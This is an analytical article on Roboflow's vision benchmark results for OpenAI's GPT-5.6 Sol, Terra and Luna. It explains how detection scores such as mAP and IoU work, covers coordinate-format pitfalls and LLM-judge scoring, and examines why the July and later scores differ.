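# Roboflow's vision tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna

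## What Roboflow tested and how its benchmark works

GPT-5.6 is a family of three AI models that OpenAI released on 9 July 2026. All three accept images and text and answer in text, which makes them vision-language models (VLMs). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the new flagship, Terra as a capable, lower-priced model, and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient of the family.

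A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, the computer-vision company Roboflow published a test of how well the three models handle images. Piotr Skalski, a machine-learning growth engineer at Roboflow, reported the results on 16 July 2026 in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* (2026). He wrote that Sol's largest gain was in object detection (finding each object of a named kind and putting a box around it), where it scored 46.2 out of 100, compared with 13.8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol read text slightly less well than GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Sol at detection and counting for about a third of the price.

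The title ranks Sol only against OpenAI's earlier models. Skalski ran the test because OpenAI had spent much of its launch stream on computer use, where a model looks at a screen and operates desktop programs, and a model can't do that well if it misreads the screen.

### Roboflow's stake in the result

Roboflow earns money from computer vision in more than one way. Its website has a free Playground where anyone can upload a picture and compare several models' answers, and its launch post, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra, and Luna)*, invited readers to try the new models there. Customers can also run Sol through Roboflow's hosted service and pay in Roboflow credits, without an OpenAI key (Roboflow, 2026). The company also develops RF-DETR, a detector that customers train on labelled pictures of their own objects. Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes such training as the usual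 choice for production systems that need precise boxes around a fixed set of objects.

None of this gives Roboflow an obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to Google, whose models it also offers, and Skalski ended up recommending Gemini for bulk detection and counting. Roboflow is more likely to be biased towards making VLMs in general look worth trying. Its detection leaderboard contains only VLMs, with no score for RF-DETR on the same pictures, so readers can't tell how much accuracy a trained detector would add. This omission happens to suit the company. Roboflow's *Compare Vision AI Models Side by Side* sensibly advises customers to test models on images like their own, which is what the Playground is for, rather than rely on an overall score.

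### How a VLM turns a picture into an answer

A language model works on tokens, the small units into which software breaks text, so the software has to turn pictures into tokens too. Usually, it cuts the image into a grid of patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which goes into the input with the text of the question. Roboflow's *Vision Evals (legacy)*, which preserves the company's previous benchmark, notes that image tokens make up most of the input and that their number varies by model. Small print and thin edges can get lost in this conversion, particularly if the provider shrinks a large picture first.

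A VLM writes its answer as text, one token after another, so it has to write out the corners of a box as digits, whereas a conventional detector outputs them directly as numbers. In the detection task, Roboflow asks for a list in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) in which every entry has a label and four whole numbers. One of the sample pictures contains 50 pills, so a complete answer has 50 labels and 200 numbers. According to Skalski, VLMs commonly become more likely to miss objects, list them twice or give wrong coordinates as the list gets longer.

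In exchange, a VLM offers flexibility. The user types "banana tree" or "solar panel hot spot" and the model looks for it, without anyone having to collect and label training pictures first. The same model can also read a date off a label or answer a question about the scene.

Recent models can also write out intermediate working before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much of this working the model does. More working takes more time and money, and whether it helps depends on the task. In Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), where a model has to combine several facts from a picture, Sol got 66.0% right at low effort and 71.7% at high effort, while the average time per question rose from 5.3 to 8.2 seconds. The worst high-effort run beat the best low-effort run, so the gain looks real. On detection, high effort more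 than doubled Sol's time per image, but its score stayed at 68.4. This may be because reasoning in words helps with inference but adds little information about where the edge of a pill lies, though Roboflow's figures aren't enough to confirm that.

Sol also has a "max" effort setting and an "ultra" mode in which several copies work in parallel. Roboflow's benchmark uses neither, so even its high-effort scores don't show the most Sol can do with a picture.

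### From six tasks to five

When Skalski published his results, he called the benchmark behind them "upcoming" and expected a release within weeks. His post covered four tasks: detection, counting, OCR (turning all the text in an image into machine-readable text) and data extraction (returning one requested item, such as a date). Roboflow's description of the Playground, dated 14 July, two days before the post, lists those four plus identification and reasoning.

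That omission matters a little for the claim in the title, because reading a screen or a diagram usually takes some reasoning about what is there, and the July post has no score for that reasoning. Skalski also didn't state how many images he used, how often he ran each model or at which reasoning effort. Such omissions are ordinary for a company blog post written a week after a launch, but readers can't calculate error bars for the July numbers from the post alone.

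Roboflow later published the benchmark under the name Vision Evals. By November 2026 it had five tasks, because the company had rebuilt OCR into a broader test that takes in data extraction. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) sets out the method, and the pages for the individual tasks show sample questions:

| Task | A sample question, paraphrased | Correct answer | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
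| Object detection | Find and box every pill | 50 boxes | Fixed rule: overlap with the correct boxes |
| Counting | How many workers are on the steel grid in the pit? | 8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
| Identification | What colour is the vehicle just left of the bright green car? | black | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
| OCR | Read the five-dial electricity meter | 99009 | Fixed rules, one for each question type |
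| Reasoning | From the driver's seat of the white sedan, on which side of the front was the collision? | left | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |

The tasks overlap. One identification question asks for the brand name on some yogurt labels, which requires reading. One reasoning question asks how many appointment slots would work for a patient who is free only from 11 a.m., which requires reading and then counting. A model that reads small text poorly could therefore score lower on three or four tasks.

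Roboflow changed the benchmark between July and November, so models can be reliably compared only on scores from the same version of the test. Sol's detection score, for example, rose from 46.2 in July to 68.4 in November, with no new version of the model in between.

### Runs, averages and the ± sign

Roboflow now runs every model three times on each task at both low and high reasoning effort, then averages the three scores at each level. Older entries predate this protocol and come from single runs, which Roboflow is gradually replacing. It has already re-run Sol on every task except OCR, where every model so far has one preliminary run at each effort level.

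Most scores have a ± figure, which is half the difference between the best and worst of the three runs. For instance, Sol's identification score at low effort is 89.6% ±4.7. Roboflow's *Visual Identification Benchmark* (2026) lists 32 samples for that task, so Sol must have answered 27, 29 and 30 questions correctly in its three runs. The worst run is 84.4% and the best is 93.8%, and half the difference is 4.7 percentage points.

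Roboflow warns that the ± is a range, not a confidence interval. All three runs use the same 32 pictures, so the ± reflects how much a model's answers vary when it sees the same picture again, but not how much its score would change with 32 different pictures. For a model that gets about 90% right, the standard error from the choice of pictures alone is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 32), or roughly 5 percentage points, and a conventional 95% interval would extend about 10 points either way. Several models on this task have a ± of 0.0 because they got the same number right in all three runs, but their scores depend on the choice of pictures just as much as Sol's does.

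Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than that calculation suggests, because every model gets the same pictures and a hard picture tends to lower every model's score. But a lead of one or two pictures on a 32-picture test is very weak evidence that one model is better at vision than another.

The overall score on the leaderboard is the unweighted mean of the five task scores at low effort. On 19 November 2026, Sol's five scores were 68.4, 74.3, 89.6, 63.6 and 66.0, which average 72.4. The tasks differ greatly in size, so single questions carry different weights. The reasoning scores move in steps consistent with a set of 151 questions. If that is the number, getting one identification picture right in all three runs adds about 0.6 points to the overall score, nearly five times the 0.13 points for a reasoning question. Identification makes up a fifth of the overall score,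 but it is a small test with the least room for improvement at the top, and it barely separates the best models. Thirteen of 73 models score 95% or more on it, and Roboflow describes the top of that board as close to saturated.

Some models that Roboflow hosts itself have no OCR result, so Roboflow averages their scores on the other four tasks and marks them with an asterisk. These averages are not directly comparable with the rest. Leaving out OCR, Sol's lowest-scoring task, would raise its average from 72.4 to 74.6.

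Roboflow says it uses low effort in the average so that all models compete on the same amount of compute. This is only loosely true, because "low" means each model's own low-compute setting, and the companies offer different controls. Claude, GPT and Grok models accept "low" or "high" as a parameter, and Gemini models have thinking levels. Most Qwen, GLM and Kimi models can only turn thinking on or off, so for them "low" means no thinking. Muse and Qwen3.8 Max cannot turn it off, so they run at their lowest setting. On the reasoning task, token use at low effort ranges from about 400 to more than 10,000 per question, partly because models need different numbers of tokens to process the image.

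### Who marks the answers

Detection and OCR can be scored without anyone's judgment. For detection, a program measures how much each predicted box overlaps the correct one and turns the results into a score called mAP, which the section on detection explains. For OCR, Roboflow's *OCR Benchmark* (2026) lists a rule for each type of question. For example, a meter reading has to match exactly, while a long transcription with a few wrong letters still gets most of the credit.

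Roboflow scores counting, identification and reasoning differently, by having Gemini 3.5 Flash judge whether each answer agrees with the correct one. It runs the judge at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token, to keep the verdicts as consistent as possible. Roboflow uses a model so that correct answers aren't rejected for their wording. If the correct answer is "8", for example, a simple text comparison would reject "there are eight workers on the grid".

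Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge, is also one of the models tested. On 10 November it ranked third in identification, a task it grades itself, with 99.0%. That is hard to reconcile with Roboflow's description of the benchmark as having "no subjective judgment", at least for three of the five tasks. The risk of bias is smaller than it would be if the judge were rating essays, because it is given the answer key and most answers are a number or a single word. But a judge can still accept loose phrasing, and it might do so more readily when the phrasing resembles its own.

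Roboflow also publishes a strict-match score, which allows a partial check on the judge's score. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly, and no model is involved in the scoring. For counting tasks, Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) requires the answer to contain exactly one whole number, which must be correct. Where the two scores agree, the judge has not inflated the result.

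Using a Google model to judge an OpenAI model made little difference to Sol's results. Sol's counting and reasoning scores were identical under the judge and the strict rule at both effort levels. On identification at low effort, its score was 89.6% under the judge and 85.4% under the strict rule.

It could make more difference to Sol's place among its rivals. On the reasoning task, one model scores 88.1% from the judge and 32.0% by strict match, and another scores 76.4% and 11.9%. Roboflow treats such gaps as a measure of verbosity. That is probably right for most of them, since a correct answer fails the strict match if the model adds an explanation. But a wrong answer that the judge accepted would fail it too, so the scores alone can't separate the two cases. Doing that would require a person to re-mark a sample, or a second judge from another company, and Roboflow's method includes neither.

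The judge also sometimes errs in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. On counting at low effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 90.1% with the judge and 91.0% by strict match, so the judge must have rejected some correct counts. The difference is about two answers across three runs. The strict-match score is also slightly higher on the reasoning task for Gemini 4 Carbon and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon. These errors are tiny, but they lower the scores of Google's own models, which counts slightly against the suspicion of favouritism. Neither method can catch a mistake in the answer key, since both assume it is correct.

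### The images, and the older test with the same name

Roboflow's methodology does not give the total number of images or say where they came from. Only the identification page states its sample size, and for counting and reasoning readers have to infer it from the size of the steps between scores. Each task page shows a few samples with their questions and answers but offers no download of the rest. Keeping most of the set private makes it harder for AI companies to train on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test, checking the answer key or judging whether the pictures resemble their own. The samples lean towards industry and retail (screws in a bin, shrink-wrapped bottles on a pallet, markings on a shipping container), roughly as one would expect given Roboflow's customers, but there are too few to show reliably what the full set is like.

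Readers looking up these scores may also find an older benchmark with the same name. Roboflow now labels it "legacy" and keeps it online mainly for models that no longer run. It has 67 pass-or-fail prompts and covers 77 models, each run once. Roboflow last ran evaluations on it on 9 July 2026, the day GPT-5.6 came out. One answer changes a model's overall score by about 1.5 points, but it can change a category score by far more. When Roboflow used this test to review Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the counting category had ten questions, so each was worth 10 points. Sonnet 5 got two right and scored 20%.

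The Playground also has rankings called Arena, which measure people's preferences using visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. A percentage or rank attributed to "Roboflow" can therefore come from the Arena votes, the 67 prompts, the unpublished July version with six tasks, or the current Vision Evals with five.

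## Object detection: how boxes are scored and what the models achieved

Skalski's case for Sol rests mostly on its detection score, which rose from 46.2 in July to 68.4 when Roboflow later ran the models again. Neither score is the percentage of objects Sol found.

### When a box counts as a hit

A bounding box is a rectangle given by four coordinates. A program scores it by comparing it with the ground truth, the correct box that a person has checked. The program calculates the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

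Suppose the true box around an egg runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200), in pixels, and a model puts its box from (120, 110) to (220, 210). Each box covers 10,000 square pixels. They share a rectangle 80 pixels wide and 90 high, or 7,200 square pixels, and together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,800, or 0.56.

The box counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.50 but as a miss at 0.75. Most people would agree that the model had found the egg, but a robot arm aiming for the centre of the box would be off by 20 pixels in one direction and 10 in the other.

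The same placement error lowers IoU much more for a small object than for a large one. If a model places a box 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low around a paragraph measuring 600 by 200 pixels, the IoU is still 0.88. The same error around a pill 30 pixels across gives an IoU of 0.29, which counts as a miss at every threshold used here.

The label has to be right too, and each true object can match only one predicted box. If a model boxes the same egg twice, the second box counts as an error.

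### From hits to average precision

A model could find every egg by covering the picture in boxes, so the score also has to penalise wrong boxes. It uses *precision*, the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and *recall*, the share of true objects that the model found.

Conventional detectors attach a confidence to every box. The scoring program sorts the boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. Say a picture has three eggs and the model returns four boxes, which turn out, in order of confidence, to be hit, miss, hit, miss. At the first hit, one box out of one is correct, so precision is 1. At the second hit, two out of three are correct, so precision is 2/3. The model never finds the third egg, which contributes 0. The average precision is the mean over the three eggs:

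(1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

The order matters a lot. If both hits had come first, the same four boxes would have scored 2/3. If the order had been miss, hit, miss, hit, they would have scored 1/3. (Standard scoring software smooths the precision curve before averaging it, which changes the result slightly.)

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all the labels. One of Roboflow's sample pictures, of a basketball game, has seven labels, including "player", "referee" and "basket rim". A rare label normally counts as much as a common one, so a model that boxes players well but never finds the rim gets a much lower mAP.

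The number after the @ is the IoU threshold. Roboflow's headline score is mAP@50, but Roboflow also publishes mAP@75 and mAP@50:95. mAP@50:95 is the average of the scores at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The egg box above would count as a hit at only two of them, 0.50 and 0.55. mAP@50 therefore mostly measures whether a model finds the objects, while the other two also measure how tightly it draws the boxes.

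### The missing confidence scores

A VLM usually returns boxes without confidence values. Roboflow prompts the model to return only labels and coordinates, so the scoring program has no confidence values to sort the boxes by. In describing its method, Roboflow doesn't say what order it uses instead.

One simple option is to give every box the same confidence. Correct and wrong boxes are then mixed throughout the list, so precision stays roughly level, and over a long list the average precision is close to precision times recall. A model that finds 80% of the objects, with 80% of its boxes correct, would score about 64. If Roboflow does something like this, Sol's 68.4 would correspond to about 83% precision and 83% recall. On the picture with 50 pills, Sol would box about 41 pills correctly and draw 9 wrong boxes. This is only a rough guide, since the real score is an average over many labels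 and pictures.

A trained detector has an advantage here because it can put its doubtful boxes at the bottom of the list. In the example with three eggs, a hundred more wrong boxes after the fourth would leave the score at 5/9. A VLM can't move its bad guesses to the bottom in this way. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of detectors that take text prompts, points out that mAP measures how well a model ranks its detections, not just whether it accepts or rejects each one.

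The obvious remedy is to ask the VLM for a confidence score for each box. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised mAP without extra computation, mainly because it ranked false boxes lower. However, self-reported scores can be badly calibrated. *SHOE* (2026), which proposes a metric for detecting interactions between people and objects, cites earlier evidence of this and offers an alternative mode that treats all predictions equally.

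Gare and colleagues also tested a more careful method. They drew each predicted box on the picture, asked a model whether the box contained the object, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. This gives better estimates but takes an extra query for every box, or 50 for a picture with 50 pills.

All the VLMs on Roboflow's leaderboard presumably share this handicap, so it shouldn't affect a comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5 much. It matters more in comparisons between a VLM's mAP and a trained detector's, because part of the gap may come from how the boxes are ranked rather than how well either model detects objects.

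### The July results

In the July test, GPT-5.5 scored 13.8, Sol 46.2, Terra 44.7 and Luna 43.3. Roboflow labelled these scores mAP@50. Sol scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.5. Luna, the cheapest of the three new models, was less than three points behind Sol, so the improvement wasn't limited to the flagship. Skalski concluded that detection had gone from a major weakness to a practical capability.

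He singled out document layout as one of the clearest strengths. Sol handled titles, paragraphs, tables, images and signatures well, which is useful because a lot of document software locates the parts of a page before reading them. Layout also suits the metric because the parts of a page are mostly large rectangles with white space around them, and a few pixels of error hardly change their IoU.

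The pictures of pills and eggs are a harder test because they show many similar objects packed closely together. Skalski reported that Sol detected most of the objects in both pictures, but he gave no scores, and Sol could still have missed many pills. These examples show that Sol can handle a crowded scene, but not how often. Skalski also described a few pictures, discussed in the next section, in which Sol drew boxes where there were no objects.

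### Why long lists of boxes go wrong

Crowded pictures are difficult for VLMs partly because the models write out boxes one at a time. After each box, the model either starts another or ends the list.

If the model ends its list too early, it leaves objects out. This seems to be a large part of the problem in practice. *LMM-Det* (2025), which trained a multimodal language model to detect objects without a specialised detection module, found that changing the mix of training data helped the model find more objects, which raised its overall score.

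A VLM can also list the same object twice, since nothing in the format prevents it. Conventional detectors often remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident box from a group that overlaps heavily. A VLM's list normally doesn't go through this step, and without confidence scores it isn't clear which duplicate to keep. Gare and colleagues observed that current models often predict too many boxes.

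The remaining problem is wrong digits in the coordinates. If a model writes 472 instead of 412, that one wrong digit moves the edge of the box by 60 units. An experiment in *LMM-Det* helps show how much the choice of digits matters. When the model always picked its most probable next token, it scored 50.5 at an IoU threshold of 0.50 and 34.4 at 0.75. When it drew at random from the likely tokens, the scores fell to 45.6 and 28.0. The share of objects it found fell much less, from 43.1% to 41.7%. So the random choices seem to have made boxes less accurate, or added bad ones, more than they made the model miss objects.

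Training can reduce some of these errors. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) describes Rex-Omni, a small model that writes coordinates as special tokens. After ordinary training on examples, it tended to produce duplicates and oversized boxes. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, corrected much of this. OpenAI may have done something similar between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which would help explain why detection improved so much while text reading did not. This is a guess, because Skalski's post gives no cause for the improvement.

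### The re-run

Roboflow later ran all four models again, three times each. The table sets their low-effort averages beside the July figures:

| Model | July, labelled mAP@50 | Re-run, mAP@50 | Re-run, mAP@75 | Re-run, mAP@50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 68.4 | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.3 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.7 | 60.6 | 40.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.8 | 43.6 | 21.1 | 22.5 |

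Sol still leads GPT-5.5 by about 25 points at mAP@50. Roboflow's *GPT-5.5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports three runs for each model, in which GPT-5.5's best score was 46.1 and Sol's worst was 67.9. Sol also scores slightly higher at the strict threshold of 0.75 than GPT-5.5 does at 0.50. High reasoning effort changes none of the four mAP@50 scores by more than 1.3 points, so the effort setting doesn't explain the lead.

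However, Sol's relative gain over GPT-5.5 is much smaller than it was in July. Sol scored 3.3 times as high as GPT-5.5 then, and 1.6 times as high in the re-run. The newer figures still support the direction of Skalski's claim about detection, but GPT-5.5 no longer looks nearly as bad as it did.

Terra and Luna are effectively tied. Luna's three runs scored between 59.9 and 62.2, and all of Terra's fell inside that range (Roboflow, 2026). Luna is ahead by about two points at the stricter thresholds, even though OpenAI sells Terra as the more capable model. Sol leads both by more than seven points, a clearer lead than in July.

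Sol finds many objects but doesn't place the edges of its boxes very accurately, so its score drops by about a third between mAP@50 and mAP@75. Another model on the leaderboard has almost the same mAP@50, at 68.1, but scores 57.3 at mAP@75, eleven points more than Sol. This imprecision hardly matters for counting pills or checking whether a page has a signature, but it might matter quite a lot for measuring a part or cropping a picture tightly.

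Some of that looseness could come from different conventions about where an object ends. For a "banana tree", a model may include the outermost leaves when the person who drew the true box left them out, or the reverse. But this affects every model on the leaderboard, so conventions alone are unlikely to explain why Sol loses more than a model that finds just as many objects.

### Why the July and later scores differ

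Roboflow's method page doesn't explain why the scores changed, so what follows is inference from the published numbers.

Perhaps the July figures were mAP@50:95 scores that Roboflow mislabeled. Sol's July score of 46.2 is close to its later mAP@50:95 of 45.2, and Luna's 43.3 is close to its later 42.0. The July figures are slightly closer to the mAP@75 scores, which were 46.1 for Sol and 42.5 for Luna.

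The other two models don't fit, though. Terra's July score is 5.1 points above its later mAP@50:95, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance because its three later runs all scored 39.6. GPT-5.5's gap is larger and in the opposite direction. It scored 13.8 in July and 22.5 later, with no later run below 21.5. If Roboflow had only mislabelled the metric, GPT-5.5 should have scored about 22 in July. A wrong label could explain part of the discrepancy, but something else must have changed, at least for GPT-5.5.

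This had happened by 6 August, three weeks after Skalski's post. An older snapshot of Roboflow (2026) from that day lists GPT-5.5 at 41.7 for detection, from a single run. Its scores for GPT-5.5 on the post's other three tasks, counting, OCR and data extraction, were still the same as in July (64.9, 91.2 and 87.6). The 41.7 also equals the lowest of GPT-5.5's three later runs, which suggests that Roboflow kept the August run as one of the three and has not changed the detection test since.

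One possible cause is that Roboflow replaced the detection images, though it evidently didn't replace the whole benchmark in those three weeks. Easier images would raise every model's score, and they might help GPT-5.5 most, since it was the weakest model and had the most room to improve. The change in difficulty would have to be rather large, because GPT-5.5's score tripled while Terra's rose by about a third.

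A change in the prompt or in the scoring seems at least as likely to me, because either can move some models much more than others. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an older collection of detection datasets, where two prompts were tested on the same pictures. Qwen2.5-VL scored 43.1 when the prompt for each picture named only the kinds of object in it. It scored 30.9 when the prompt named every kind in the dataset, as is normal for detection, because it had many more chances to report things that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 41.9 to 33.7.

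The coordinate format is another possible explanation, since Skalski found that the wrong one lowered the GPT-5.6 models' scores by around 15 points. If Roboflow asked GPT-5.5 for boxes in a format that didn't suit it, some of that 13.8 would reflect the prompt rather than the model's vision. The software might also have misread its answers. Either mistake would produce roughly the pattern in the table, with one model scoring far too low in July and then a sudden recovery, but nothing Roboflow has published confirms that either occurred.

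Two programs can compute different mAP scores from the same predictions. When Roboflow introduced standardised scores for models trained on its platform, it noted in the post *Launch* that people sometimes implement mAP incorrectly and that comparisons without a standard method are unreliable. Robicheaux and colleagues found that switching between two common tools hardly changed the scores on a popular benchmark but changed them more on their new one.

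None of these explanations alone accounts for all four rows. The close matches for Sol and Luna may be a coincidence, since they are only two of the four. Until Roboflow explains the difference, the re-run is the better evidence because it has three runs per model and a published scoring rule. The 13.8 in particular is a poor basis for judging how much OpenAI's models have improved.

### What a trained detector still does better

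A trained detector needs labelled pictures, but it learns from them what the user means by an object's name, where the edges of the box should go and which lookalikes to ignore.

In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux and colleagues assembled 100 public datasets with objects that are uncommon on the internet or hard to recognise from their names, such as types of plastic and signs of disease in medical scans. Small YOLO detectors trained on each dataset averaged between 54.9 and 56.5 mAP, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11.6 when given only the class names. The researchers suspected that missing confidence scores and overlapping boxes partly explained the VLMs' low scores.

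The trained detectors needed a fair amount of data to reach those scores. With only ten labelled examples of each kind of object, the same YOLO models scored between 20 and 24. More elaborate methods did much better with so few examples, and the winning team in a competition on 20 of the datasets reached 50.4.

VLMs have improved since then. On those 20 datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.5 from class names alone, and Gare and colleagues later measured 21.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding written instructions and example pictures raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 23.9, less than half of the winning team's score. The gap was widest on medical images, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.6 with the instructions and examples, and the winning team scored 42.9.

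Neither paper tested GPT-5.6, which came out later, and the gap has probably narrowed further. Sol's 45.2 on Roboflow's leaderboard isn't directly comparable with YOLO's 55, though, because the two scores come from different pictures. The 100 datasets behind YOLO's score were chosen to be hard for a model given only the objects' names, so Sol could score far lower on them.

A trained detector also outputs a confidence score, which its user can filter by. A factory that must not miss a cracked part can set the threshold low and have a person check the extra alarms, while one that mostly wants to avoid stopping the line can set it high. This works because the detector learned its confidence from pictures like the ones it will be used on. Some prompted models also output a confidence score, but it can be hard to use. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* reports that the same object might get 0.78 under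 one prompt and 0.15 under another.

Roboflow says that for a fixed production task, a small model trained on the customer's own data is usually more accurate, faster and far cheaper per image. It suggests trying out an idea with a VLM and then training its own detector, RF-DETR. The advice is sensible, but Roboflow has an interest in it because, although RF-DETR's open licence allows commercial use, the company sells the service for training and running it. Roboflow staff also co-wrote both of the papers on the 100 datasets. The results in those papers are large enough that Roboflow's involvement probably doesn't change the conclusion for unusual objects. It is less clear how much a trained detector would improve on a VLM for ordinary objects that the VLM already recognises well, like eggs or paragraphs.

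Preparing training data also takes time. Robicheaux and colleagues spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing their 100 datasets, or about 17 hours each, even though they started from public collections that other people had already annotated. For someone who needs to find solar panel hot spots in a few dozen photographs, Sol's looser boxes may well be the better choice.

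## Coordinate formats and large images: where the boxes go wrong

A model can recognise every pill in a photograph and still score badly because its coordinates are wrong. Roboflow found that asking GPT-5.6 for coordinates in the wrong format lowers its score by about 15 points, and that on very large pictures Sol sometimes draws boxes where there are no objects.

### Two ways to write the same box

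Four numbers define a box, and the software that reads them must use the same order and scale as the model. Roboflow got the best results from GPT-5.6 with absolute pixel coordinates in the order left, top, right, bottom (x, y, x, y). Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with y first and both coordinates scaled from 0 to 1000, so 500 is halfway across or down an image of any size.

Take an image 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high, with an object that runs from 400 to 800 across and from 120 to 600 down. In the pixel format, its box is (400, 120, 800, 600). In the scaled format, the top edge is 120 / 1,200 × 1,000 = 100, the left edge is 400 / 1,600 × 1,000 = 250, and the whole box is (100, 250, 500, 500). Suppose a model writes that second answer, which is exactly right. The score then depends on how the software reads it:

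| How the software reads (100, 250, 500, 500) | Resulting box in pixels | IoU with the true box |
|---|---|---|
| y first, scaled (correct) | x 400–800, y 120–600 | 1.00 |
| x first, scaled | x 160–800, y 300–600 | 0.45 |
| y first, pixels | x 250–500, y 100–500 | 0.15 |
| x first, pixels | x 100–500, y 250–500 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the software reads a box in Gemini's format as if it were in GPT-5.6's best format. The misread box and the correct one share 25,000 of the 267,000 square pixels they cover together. Even swapping the coordinate order alone turns a perfect answer into a miss at the 0.50 threshold.

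The size of the error varies from picture to picture, which makes the mistake hard to notice. On an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the two scales are the same. If an object is near the diagonal from top left to bottom right, its box barely moves when x and y are swapped. Someone who tries three or four pictures could easily conclude that the model is only a bit inaccurate.

### Where the 15 points go

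Skalski doesn't say which wrong format lowered the GPT-5.6 models' scores by those 15 mAP points. If the software had misread every box as in the last row of the table, the score would have dropped almost to zero. Sol scored 46.2 in July. If that was its score in the right format, losing 15 points would leave about two thirds of it. More likely, Sol mostly wrote the format he asked for but placed the boxes less accurately, or used pixel coordinates for some of the images.

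*FindIt* (2026), a benchmark of how well general-purpose models locate objects, shows that the effect of coordinate order varies a lot between models. It asked each model for the same boxes in several formats and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 when asked for JSON with y first, but only 6 with x first. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 38 in JSON with either order, though in plain text it dropped from 42 with x first to 34 with y first. These figures are rough because *FindIt* used only 20 queries per format for the commercial models.

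When the researchers asked the open models for the centre, width and height of each box, nearly every score was zero. When they read the same numbers as corner coordinates instead, most scores rose to between 50 and 75. The models had found the objects but ignored the requested format and written the kind of box they usually write. Software can't easily detect this error, because the JSON is valid either way.

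GPT-5.4's steady results suggest that the order of the coordinates isn't the main problem for OpenAI's models. But *FindIt* always read GPT-5.4's numbers as pixels, so it didn't test the 0–1000 scale, which could account for more of Sol's loss. A model that works in pixels has to use the picture's width and height to convert every edge to that scale, and the conversion could introduce small errors.

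OpenAI's earlier guide, *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding*, recommends a scaled format, with boxes given as x, y, x, y on a grid from 0 to 999. It recommends this format because the boxes are easy to crop, draw and pass to other software, but it doesn't compare the format with pixel coordinates. Roboflow compared formats, so its advice is the better guide to accuracy with GPT-5.6.

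### Does every model get the same prompt?

The detection page of Roboflow's Vision Evals shows five sample pictures with their prompts under the words "The models are asked". All five prompts request y first, on the 0–1000 scale, under the JSON key "box_2d". When *FindIt* let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose its own format, the model also put y first and used the key "box_2d". So the sample prompts follow a Google model's conventions and use the format that Skalski had advised against for GPT-5.6.

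It isn't certain that Sol received this prompt. Roboflow says that it gives every model the same samples, but not whether it changes the prompt's wording from model to model. Roboflow's *OpenAI*, the manual page for its tool that runs GPT models, describes a separate prompt for each generation, chosen using a large benchmark. The prompt for GPT-5.2 and newer models requests x, y, x, y in pixels. Roboflow may also have varied the prompt in Vision Evals and printed only one version as an example, but the plainer reading of the Vision Evals page is that all models get the same prompt.

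If they do, Sol's 68.4 probably understates how well it can locate objects. Adding back the full 15 points would bring it to about 83, close to the top of the leaderboard, but that would be too generous because the 15 points come from the July test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the later ones. GPT-6.1 Terra, also an OpenAI model, currently leads with 84.7. If it got the same prompt, OpenAI's newer models handle the format well.

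The prompt might also explain why Sol's score drops so much at the stricter IoU thresholds. Slightly wrong conversions would produce boxes on the right objects with edges in the wrong places. Rounding to whole steps is a smaller problem. On a picture 2,000 pixels wide, one step is 2 pixels, which matters only for very small objects. In one of OpenAI's examples for GPT-5.4, the box around a licence number on a police form is 7 steps high, so moving it up by one step lowers its IoU to 6/8, or 0.75.

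Comparing Sol with GPT-5.5 is more reliable than comparing it with Gemini. Roboflow's tool requests pixel coordinates from both OpenAI models, so a prompt for scaled coordinates would presumably put both at a disadvantage, though perhaps not an equal one. It would not disadvantage Gemini.

Using a single prompt still makes sense because many customers will write one prompt and try it on several models, so a model that copes with any format is more useful to them. *FindIt* acknowledges that this robustness matters, but scores each model in its best format so that formatting trouble doesn't hide its ability to locate objects. Even then, GPT-5.4 averaged 42.5 on the single-label detection tests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 58.2. At least for those older models, the format doesn't explain why OpenAI was behind.

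### Boxes in rows

In the second kind of failure, which Skalski found in a few cases, Sol returned boxes in seemingly random parts of the image, many of them overlapping no object. The boxes often formed straight rows or evenly spaced groups unrelated to the picture's contents. A wrong format can't produce this pattern by itself, because misreading coordinates shifts and stretches the real layout but doesn't line up scattered objects in rows.

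Roboflow sent the examples to OpenAI. According to Skalski, OpenAI's team confirmed that Sol becomes less stable on images of around 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort makes it more stable but costs more.

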